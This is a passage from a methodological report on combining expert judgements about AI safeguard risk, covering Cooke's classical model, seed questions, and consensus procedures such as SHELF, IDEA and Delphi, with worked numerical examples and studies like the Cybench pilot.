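Even for one safeguard, subtracting the median risk with it from the median risk without it may not give the median expert's estimate of the risk removed. Suppose three other experts, D, E and F, estimate the annual risk, in per cent, without and with a safeguard.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
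| E | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| F | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Median | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

The difference between the medians is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 percentage points, but the median reduction is 1.9. The 1.1 comes from subtracting D's risk with the safeguard from E's risk without it, so it doesn't describe any expert's opinion. Means don't have this problem, since the difference between them, 4.33 − 1 = 3.33 points, is also the mean reduction.

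The two calculations can even give effects in opposite directions. If the pairs were (1, 1.5), (3, 0) and (4, 4.5), two of the three experts would expect the safeguard to increase the risk by half a point, but the median risk would fall from 3 to 1.5.

Something similar happened when Parry and colleagues told their respondents the results of the laboratory trial. Among the 65 who answered again, the median probability of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the median change in individual forecasts was zero, because 26 people lowered theirs, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

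The 0.85-point gap in the 2025 survey is also a difference between medians. But Williams and colleagues asked the same people for both forecasts, so anyone with the individual answers could calculate each expert's reduction and report the median, mean and spread of those reductions.

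## Weighting experts by test questions: Cooke's classical model

An analyst who weights A, B and C equally treats them as equally good judges of their own uncertainty. If two of them had a record of giving ranges that missed the truth far too often, few analysts would give their distributions as much weight as the third's. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst creates such a record by first asking the experts seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the experts don't. The analyst then combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool, with each expert's weight based on her answers to the seed questions. The model is called classical because, as in classical hypothesis testing, the analyst treats each expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the true answers fit it.

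### From answers to weights

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens (2008) report in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that how well experts do on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict how well they do on questions from their field. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) weighted eight experts on American steel in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*. They give the example of asking what fraction of the country's pig iron Indiana consumed in a certain period.

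For every seed, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, to which she has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst then counts how many of the true values fell into each bin. With N seeds, let sₖ be the share of true values in bin k and pₖ the probability the expert gave that bin. The test statistic is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

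where an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are correct and the seeds are independent of one another, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the T she got. A score near zero means that her probabilities are very unlikely to be correct.

Suppose there are ten seeds and the counts are 1, 4, 4, 1. Then

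T = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45)] = 0.89,

and the calibration score is 0.83. The table compares this with three other results.

| True values in the four bins | T | Calibration score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | none |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | none, or ranges slightly too wide |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | ranges too narrow |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 | medians too low |

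The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83. The expert in the last row missed only one value with her 90% ranges, but she scores almost as badly as the expert who missed six, because every true value was above her median.

An expert could get a respectable calibration score by giving very wide ranges every time, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated her distributions are. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% of its width at each end. This is the intrinsic range. The analyst also chooses a background distribution over it, either uniform or log-uniform (uniform on the logarithmic scale). If rₖ is the background probability of bin k, the information score for that seed is

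Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the expert's overall score is the average over all seeds. For example, suppose the range covers six factors of ten, the background is log-uniform, and an expert puts her median in the middle with her 5th and 95th percentiles a factor of ten away on either side. Her information score is 0.70. If she halved the width of her range on the log scale, it would rise to 1.31.

An expert's unadjusted weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. Calibration matters much more, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. If the expert with counts of 3, 2, 2, 3 had three times the information score of the one with 1, 4, 4, 1, she would still get less than 1% of their combined weight.

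The last step is to choose a cut-off for the calibration score. Experts who score below it get no weight, and the analyst rescales the other weights to add up to one. To compare cut-offs, the analyst treats the pool each one produces as a virtual expert, reads off its percentiles for every seed question, and scores it in the same way as the real experts. With three experts, this means comparing the best-calibrated expert alone, the best two, and all three. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the virtual expert the highest product of calibration and information scores.

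The analyst could instead choose the weights that maximise the virtual expert's score, but Cooke and Goossens found that those weights often didn't reflect the individual experts' performance. In a study of Dutch office rents, they would have given weight to one portfolio manager and none to another who was better calibrated. Cooke and Goossens's rule also discourages strategic answers. Cooke proved that, over a large number of seeds, an expert maximises her expected weight only by stating what she really believes.

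### The tail beyond the 95th percentile

The three percentiles do not determine the shape of the tail, so the classical model sets it with its own rule. It spreads the probability within each bin according to the background distribution, and the top bin ends where the intrinsic range ends. This rule can affect the mean of the risk removed more than the weights do.

In the invented panel, the range for the risk removed runs from A's 5th percentile to C's 95th percentile, which is 6.6 × 10⁻³. With a uniform background, the 10% extension moves the upper end to 7.3 × 10⁻³. A's top 5% of probability is then spread evenly between her 95th percentile, 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, and that upper end. The average value in this bin is about 3.7 × 10⁻³, so the bin adds 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to her mean, more than 90 times the mean of her fitted lognormal.

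| How the analyst completes the curves | A's mean | Mean of the equal-weight linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted lognormal | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Log-uniform, 10% extension | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Log-uniform, 20% extension | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Uniform, 10% extension | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The uniform range would begin below zero, so the last row starts it at zero. The pool's mean changes by less than a factor of two between rows because C supplies most of it in each one. But if A did best on the seed questions and received all the weight, the expected benefit of the safeguard would be $1.9 million a year with the lognormal and between $120 million and $310 million a year with the other curves.

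Most of that increase comes from C. If C weren't on the panel, B's 95th percentile would set the upper end of the range, and A's mean with a uniform background would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. Adding C raises that mean more than fortyfold, although A's answers are unchanged. The increase would be the same even if C failed the cut-off and got no weight, because the range has to contain every expert's percentiles.

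The seed questions barely test the upper tail. With ten seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert should have, on average, only 0.5 true values above her 95th percentile, and the calibration score does not depend on how far above it a value lies. A true value 1% higher than her 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher. Cooke and Goossens chose their information score partly because it is insensitive to the tails. This makes the weights more stable, but they then depend very little on the part of the distribution that supplies most of the mean.

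An analyst who needs the mean can apply the weights from the seed questions to the fitted lognormals. The tail of each expert's distribution then depends only on that expert's own answers, though it's worth repeating the calculation with another family of curves.

### Do performance weights work better than equal ones?

Analysts had used the model with 45 panels by 2006, on subjects that included nuclear accidents, volcanoes and information security. Cooke and Goossens compared three distributions for each panel: the pool with performance weights, the pool with equal weights, and the best single expert. Performance weights had the highest product of the two scores in 27 panels. In 15 others, the best expert received all the weight, so the weighted pool was that person's distribution. Equal weights did best in one panel and the best expert in two. Weighting can't make up for poor performance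 by every expert on a panel. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, the four experts and every combination of them had calibration scores of about 0.0001.

These comparisons tested the pools on the same seeds that had set the weights, which favours performance weights. Clemen raised the problem in 2008 and removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing value. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance.

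Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If weights are proportional to how probable each expert made the results, both experts get half the weight, and the pool gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A removed head also gets 32%. Over ten tosses, this lowers the probability the pool gives the results by a factor of about 100, though nothing is wrong with the original weights.

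Larger test sets reduce the problem. Cooke split the seeds of 13 panels in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did significantly better, and that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same 62 sets of seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

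Colson and Cooke then examined 33 newer studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seeds and testing them on the rest. The product of the calibration and information scores was higher with performance weights in 26 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if the methods were equally good. At this split, however, the performance-weighted pools had only about 75% of the calibration score of the equal-weight pools. Their advantage on new questions came entirely from being narrower, which gave them about twice the information score and so a product about 1.5 times as high (0.75 × 2).

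Critics object that such a comparison judges the model by its own measure. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small because it is typically like a drop from 0.6 to 0.5, while individual experts' scores often differ by several orders of magnitude. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants a usable range for an everyday quantity, but it is less persuasive when a narrow range could leave out the catastrophe that would justify the safeguard.

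In one of the 33 panels, on ice sheets, ten experts answered 11 seed questions. The equal-weight pool had a calibration score of 0.49 and an information score of 0.52. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.40 and 1.55, the same as the best expert, which implies that this expert received all the weight. If the two pooled distributions had the same shape, the difference of 1.03 in information would make the performance-weighted one about 2.8 times narrower. The equal-weight pool includes a tenth of the probability that each expert gives to a very large loss of ice, while the performance-weighted pool includes only the best expert's probability.

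Discounting a minority's warning can be right. In a study of the Amsterdam stock exchange, some experts expected a large fall on one day, the performance-weighted pool gave their forecasts little influence, and the fall didn't happen. But traders get a new opening price every morning, so an analyst can find out within weeks whether such warnings tend to be false alarms.

The evidence on central estimates is also favourable. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) used 530 experts' answers to 580 seeds to compare point predictions with a plain average of the experts' medians. The median of the equal-weight pool improved on that average by 46%, and the median of the performance-weighted pool improved on it by 65%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, and weighting added the rest. The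 comparison didn't examine the mean, which the cost test uses.

A recent experiment with AI models suggests that weights help most when the experts differ in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) treats language models as the experts and weights their answers to multiple-choice questions by each model's logarithmic score on seed questions from the same subject. With three similar leading models, the weighted pool answered 94.0% of the questions on one standard test correctly, compared with 93.9% for equal weights. With seven models of mixed quality, the figures were 94.3% and 92.1%. The seed questions came from the same tests as the other questions, so skill on one was almost certain to carry over to the other.

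Much of the evidence for Cooke's model comes from papers he co-authored. But he and Goossens made the data available to other researchers, and several of the critical tests used them.

### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that they often aren't. In one panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions of the world in 2016. If that year was unexpectedly violent everywhere, all eight numbers could fall above a well-calibrated expert's ranges, and the score would count them as eight independent errors even though they had a common cause.

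In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts got a calibration score below 0.05, when only about 5% should. This worst case had 100 strongly related seeds. With ten seeds, the highest rate was 14%. Adding seeds of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 on the scale Calleo uses, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent seeds.

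The remedy is to replace the number of seeds in the formula for T with the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were equivalent to only five independent ones, T would be half as large. The score of the expert with counts of 3, 2, 2, 3 would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, and the score of the expert with 1, 4, 4, 1 would rise from 0.83 to 0.93. The better expert's score would then be 16 times the other's instead of about 460 times.

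Calleo re-analysed 45 published studies in this way. If each study's seeds were worth half as many independent ones, more than 5% of the total weight would move to other experts in 44% of the studies, and a different expert would have the most weight in 9%. For three panels with 18 to 21 seeds, Calleo estimated that the seeds were worth 11 to 13 independent ones, though these estimates depend on which seeds the analyst assumes to be related.

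In the simulations with strong dependence, correcting the weights made the pools' errors on new questions slightly larger, even though the corrected scores were more accurate. The uncorrected score penalised everyone too harshly, but it penalised the worst experts most, which helped. Pools without the cut-off had errors 13% to 19% smaller than those of equally weighted pools. Pools with an optimised cut-off did little better than equally weighted ones, and sometimes no better. They usually put nearly all the weight on one or two people.

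The cut-off can also make the result fragile. In the study of office rents, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 seeds one at a time. For eight of them, this changed the combined distribution by about as much as the experts differed from one another, because it reversed the order of two portfolio managers' calibration scores. An analyst should at least repeat the calculation leaving out each seed and each expert in turn, and report how much each omission changes the mean of the risk removed.

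### What could serve as seeds for AI safeguards

Cooke and Goossens argue that any question suitable for expert judgement must have related measurements, since otherwise nobody would have relevant expertise. If an analyst can't find seed questions that people accept as relevant, they advise giving up performance weights and settling for another aim, such as describing the range of views in the field. Three kinds of measurement might provide seed questions for AI safeguards.

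Developers have unpublished results from red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a safeguard. A company could use its results as test questions, asking outside experts how many of 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a virus got through the filter, or how many hours passed before the first success. These questions are closely related to the filter's effectiveness, but results from one filter share a cause in the way Calleo describes. The company also chooses which results to use, and experts who have worked with it may already know some of them. An independent analyst could reduce these problems by collecting results from several developers and choosing the questions without the companies' involvement.

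Counts of future incidents are easier to obtain. The experts could forecast how many cases of a certain kind of misuse a public database will record next quarter. However, Cooke and Goossens count similar seed questions as a failure in a study of space debris, where experts estimated how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Incident counts could fail in the same way. They also depend on who reports incidents, so an expert could understand misuse well and still predict the count badly.

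The results of controlled trials are better measured than incident counts, and organisers can collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Parry and colleagues collected such forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices, which the non-profit Active Site ran with 153 participants over eight weeks. The median forecast of all 77 respondents was that 12% of the novices would complete the three main tasks with the internet alone, and 27% with language models as well. The actual rates were about 7% and 5%, so the forecasts were almost twice and about five times the actual rates.

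Parry and colleagues also scored the respondents' quantile forecasts on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If an analyst gave weight only to these 15, the panel's 17 virologists would have no influence on a question about making viruses. That might be right, since the virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. But the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and a forecaster who overestimated the novices' skill probably lost points on several of the 12 questions.

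Active Site or others could repeat the trial with newer models. This would provide new seed questions and show whether the same people score best again. After seeing the first results, the respondents expected a median success rate of 7% with language models in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that if the differences between experts didn't persist beyond the seeds, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weights. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because valid and reliable measures of expertise are hard to construct. The split-sample tests partly answer this objection by showing that differences between experts persist somewhat from one set of seeds to another. But every question in those tests had an answer that someone could look up, and the seeds of one study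 usually resemble each other more than they resemble the question the study was for.

In some applications, the seed questions have been fairly close to the questions of interest. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, and the questions of interest were the same ratios for levels more than 3.5 metres above it. An expert who understands the prediction model's errors at 2 metres probably knows something about its errors at 3.5 metres, because the quantity is the same.

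Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, weighted ten specialists by their answers about past changes in food prices. The specialists forecast how prices would change after Britain left the European Union, an event that Barons and Aspinall describe as having no parallel in modern history. The weighted median for leaving without a trade deal was a rise of 22.5% by June 2020, with a 90% range from 1% to 52%. The forecasts assumed that Britain would leave on 29 March 2019. It didn't, so nobody can score them as given. The specialists had at least seen food prices rise and fall many times before, and had seen what caused the changes.

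The seed questions resemble the yearly probability of a catastrophe even less. In the earlier illustration, A and C differed by a factor of 5 about the filter's effectiveness and by a factor of 200 about the probability of a catastrophe without it. Red-team results would test their judgement about the filter. Laboratory trials are somewhat more relevant to the probability of a catastrophe, but they provide little evidence about how many people will try to start an epidemic, or whether an attacker who makes a virus can also spread it.

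The survey by Parry and colleagues allows a rough check because the same people also forecast the probability of a large outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.18% among the 15 best forecasters of the trial, compared with 0.3% among all respondents. The quartiles within the top group were 0.01% and 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. Selecting the best forecasters therefore changed the median by less than a factor of two and left most of the disagreement in place. An analyst using these seeds would have little basis for preferring the high estimates or the low ones, although 15 people are too few for a firm conclusion and other seeds might separate the two more clearly.

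An analyst who doubts that skill on the seed questions carries over to the question about catastrophes can still use them to check the equal-weight pool. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as that pool's calibration is acceptable. If the pool scores very badly on the easier questions about filters and laboratory work, the analyst should find out why before using any pool of the same experts' answers.

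## Having the group agree on one distribution

An analyst can bring the experts together, let them question one another and ask them to agree on one distribution, instead of combining their separate answers with a formula. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls this group consensus method behavioural aggregation. Unlike a formula, discussion can correct a misread question or bring out evidence that only one expert knows. However, the group can also agree on a distribution that none of the experts believes.

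### What each procedure asks the group to agree on

The best-known consensus procedure is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes its steps. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and takes them through a practice question. The experts tell one another about their expertise, their sources and any stake they have in the answer. Each expert then privately gives a minimum and a maximum, followed by a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows all the curves to the group and asks about the differences. The group then chooses a common distribution, and the facilitator tells the experts what it implies so that they can correct it.

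In SHELF, the experts try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence, though their own beliefs may still differ. A can agree that such an observer would take C's argument seriously, even if it hasn't persuaded her. If the group still can't agree, the experts can split into two camps, each with its own distribution, and the analyst must then keep the two distributions separate or pool them.

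Earthquake analysts use a different procedure, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose 1997 report, by Budnitz and colleagues, followed the dispute over Livermore's hazard estimates. A team hears from experts who advocate particular models, questions them, and builds a distribution that represents the range of technically defensible views. The experts don't have to give up their own models. For the invented panel, the team might decide that the evidence supports weights of 45% each for A's and B's models and 10% for C's, which gives a mean of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The result is a linear pool with weights that the team chose and has to defend.

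The Delphi method is older and usually keeps the experts apart. As *Forecasting* (2020) describes it, they answer anonymously, receive a statistical summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. This repeats until the experts agree or no longer want to change their answers. In some versions, experts with extreme answers also give their reasons.

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion to Delphi and drops the search for consensus. According to *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, the experts first answer privately. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. Finally, they answer privately again, and the analyst combines the second answers with a formula,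 usually quantile averaging.

In IDEA, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values for each quantity, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The analyst then adjusts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. In the guide, this adjustment is made on the raw scale, which works badly for a quantity like the risk removed. Suppose B were only 60% confident in her range of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, with a best guess of 1 × 10⁻⁵. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each end's distance from the best guess by 90/60. The lower end becomes −2.8 × 10⁻⁶, an impossible value, which the analyst would replace with zero under the guide's method. The same adjustment on the logarithmic scale gives a sensible range, from 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

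IDEA also doesn't specify whether a "best guess" is a mean, a median or the most likely value. For a lognormal curve as wide as B's, the mean is about seven times the most likely value, so an analyst who needs the mean has to ask which of the three the expert meant.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard use of IDEA assumes that the experts' judgements are independent. Discussion makes them less independent because everyone has heard the same arguments. Ten similar second-round answers may therefore contain little more information than two or three would.

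### What the panel would be agreeing to

Suppose A, B and C meet and settle on a 90% interval from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the facilitator fits a lognormal curve to it. The median is halfway between the two ends on the logarithmic scale, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each end is 1.5 log10 units from the median, so the standard deviation is 1.5 / 1.645 = 0.91. The mean is then

3.2 × 10⁻⁵ × exp((0.91 × ln 10)² / 2) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁴,

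and the expected benefit is $287 million a year. This median is only about 1.5 times the logarithmic pool's, but the mean is about seven times as high because the curve is wider. The table shows how the result would change with other intervals.

| Agreed 90% interval | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |
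| Same median, each expert's original width | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |

The agreed width thus matters more than the agreed median, and a group uses its time poorly if it spends most of its meeting on the median and then settles the range quickly. Raising the upper end of the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 roughly triples the median but multiplies the mean by about 18.

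In the last row, A persuades the others that the safeguard might achieve even less, and the group lowers the bottom of the interval tenfold but keeps the top. The median falls but, surprisingly, the mean rises by about three quarters, just enough for the expected benefit to exceed the safeguard's cost of $500 million. This happens because a lognormal curve is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so stretching it downwards also lengthens the upper tail beyond 1 in 1,000. Even in the first row, about two thirds of the mean comes from values above the agreed interval, and the group never discussed those values. The facilitator should therefore also ask for the chance of exceeding 1 in 100. That chance is 0.3% under the first curve and 0.7% under the last, and the experts may have reasons to reject either figure.

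The group might also reject a curve with a single peak. Williams, Wilson and Wilson consider it an advantage of SHELF that groups usually choose a single-peaked curve. In their study of a medical test, the equal-weight pool implied that the test might well detect 80% or 100% of certain cases but probably not 90%, and they could think of no reason why. There could be a reason for separate peaks in the safeguard's distribution if A and C rely on rival models of how attackers fail. A smooth curve with one peak would then misrepresent what the discussion had established.

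### Whether discussion improves the estimates

Williams, Wilson and Wilson tested SHELF against two formulas with three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Each specialist answered ten seed questions alone, then all three answered them again as a group.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
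|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model had the most accurate medians, while the group did best on the other two scores, which depend on the whole distribution. The group's distributions were narrower than those from either formula. Williams, Wilson and Wilson warn that this could be overconfidence, but the logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow distribution far from the true value, so it probably did little harm on these questions.

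With three people and ten questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the group, because its members were answering for the second time and had facilitators to explain the questions. On two questions where everyone had guessed too high, the group came closer after reconsidering the question's time period. The specialists might have made the same correction privately, without having to agree. A fairer test would compare the group's distribution with a pool of private answers given after the discussion.

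IDEA collects such private answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on and around the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. Fifty-eight took part in the second round, and 45 of them changed at least one answer. Hemming and colleagues conclude that the discussion improved individual and group judgements, though not every change improved an answer.

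Some of the improvement came from correcting extreme answers, as in the starfish question that the practical guide uses as an example. Before the discussion, all but one member of a group expected at most 0.5 starfish per survey tow, but the remaining answer raised the group's average to 10.16. Three members then revised their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. In the comments from the reef study, one participant explained that an answer of 60 had been a mistake and replaced it with 0.6. Discussion is a good way to find such errors, but the median of the first answers would also have been at most 0.5. Discussion therefore helps less when the alternative is a formula that resists outliers.

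The guide also cites a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues, based on a geopolitical forecasting tournament, as evidence that a single round of discussion makes answers more accurate. As with the reef questions, people could check these forecasts against actual outcomes within months or years.

Other experiments have had mixed results, and *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) offers an explanation. When everyone has equal influence, communication should make the group's average more accurate. When some people have more influence than others, the effect depends on whether they pull the average towards the truth or away from it. Open discussion is thus riskiest when a lone dissenter is right. The panel's average on the logarithmic scale corresponds to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, so if the true value is near C's estimate, only C can pull the average in the right direction. If persuasiveness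 is unrelated to knowledge, the most persuasive expert then has only a one in three chance of helping, compared with two in three if the true value is near A's estimate.

Splitting the experts into several groups limits how far one persuasive person can shift the result. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compared the estimates that small groups agreed on with the results of seven rules for combining their members' first answers, and found that none of the rules substantially improved accuracy without deliberation. With more than one group, an analyst can also see whether separate discussions lead to the same answer, which they didn't in a recent study of AI risk.

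### The Cybench pilot

Several studies of AI risk have used IDEA. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* used it with 33 participants to score issues in AI, national security and human enhancement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also adopts it, and summarises the first answers by their median so that outliers affect the discussion less.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes the individual answers from a pilot, so readers can see how the discussion affected them. The experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. To indicate the model's ability, Murray and colleagues used five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. These had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each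 exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. The probability of success without a model was given as 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

Seven experts, in two groups, completed all the questions in a two-hour online workshop. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Murray and colleagues then excluded two experts who had misread the question.

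On the easiest exercise, the first answers in the published record ranged from 25% to 75%. After five minutes of discussion, they ranged from 25.5% to 30%, mainly because one expert lowered their answer from 75% to 30%. For the hardest exercise, the record contains answers from five people.

| Hardest exercise | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% |
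| Group B | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

The members of each group nearly agreed with each other, but the groups' averages were 34 percentage points apart. The average of the five final answers was 58%, and no answer was within ten points of that.

The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B reasoned that few people know how to use a model well, and that real malware development involves many connected problems, so success on isolated exercises means little. If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, they would have found the experts almost unanimous and might have reported either 72% or 38% with some confidence.

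The groups may have reached different answers because their members differed from the start, not because of the discussion. On the second exercise, Group A's first answers ranged from 35% to 55% and Group B's from 25% to 30%. However, the first answers to the later exercises weren't independent, because each group had already discussed the earlier ones. The pilot shows that discussion can narrow the range of a group's answers, but not that it makes them more accurate, because nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

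### Dominance, anchoring and false agreement

A written record of every answer before and after discussion helps an analyst find out why a group converged. One person may have dominated, deciding the result through rank or manner. In that case, the group's final answers will be close to that person's first answers across many questions, and the other members will have changed their answers more.

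To check whether one expert had dominated the group, Williams, Wilson and Wilson correlated the errors in the group's medians with each expert's errors. They concluded from correlations of 0.86, 0.80 and −0.14 that nobody had dominated. This is weak evidence, because the first two experts' errors had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. The group could have followed just one of them and its errors would still have correlated with both experts' errors. A facilitator can reduce the risk of dominance by showing the first answers without names and asking for the reasons behind both high and low estimates before the group discusses a compromise.

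Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Answers may cluster around a figure the analyst supplied, or drift with the order of the questions. In the Cybench pilot, all seven final answers on the easiest exercise were within five percentage points of the supplied 25%, and two were 25.5%, though that may be reasonable for such an easy exercise. Some participants also reported feeling pushed to raise their estimates each time, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Giving the groups different orders would have shown how much the order mattered. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, and holding back background data until the experts have given their first answers.

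False agreement occurs when experts accept a figure they don't believe, perhaps out of politeness or because the meeting has run late. A large change without an argument to explain it is a sign of false agreement. Under the panel's agreed interval, the chance that the risk removed exceeds 1 in 100,000 is 71%, but A originally put it at 2.3%. The chance that it is below 1 in 10,000 is also 71%, and C originally put that at 2.3%. To believe the agreed distribution, each of them would have needed evidence strong enough to multiply her odds by about 100. If the notes contain no such evidence, the experts have compromised.

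The compromise may still be what an impartial observer would believe, but the facilitator should record it as a compromise and keep the first answers beside it. As a further check, the facilitator can ask each expert for another private answer after the meeting. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues criticise policies at the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that call for consensus but give little or no advice on how to reach it. Telling experts to agree without giving them a procedure makes false agreement more likely.

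### What 272 experts still disagreed about

A large anonymous survey avoids some of these pressures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in up to three online rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the written reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

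Some questions asked the experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable different groups of people and organisations were and how much responsibility they bore. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

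The study set no consensus threshold for the severity of harm. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the study reports the average distribution, which is a linear pool with equal weights. The experts still disagreed about catastrophic outcomes after all three rounds. Their disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment (AI systems that pursue unintended goals) and dangerous capabilities, than for risks such as cybercrime.

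An analyst should also be cautious about consensus on a coarse scale. If the lowest option were "lowers the yearly risk by less than 1 percentage point", A, B and C would probably all choose it, even though their medians differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

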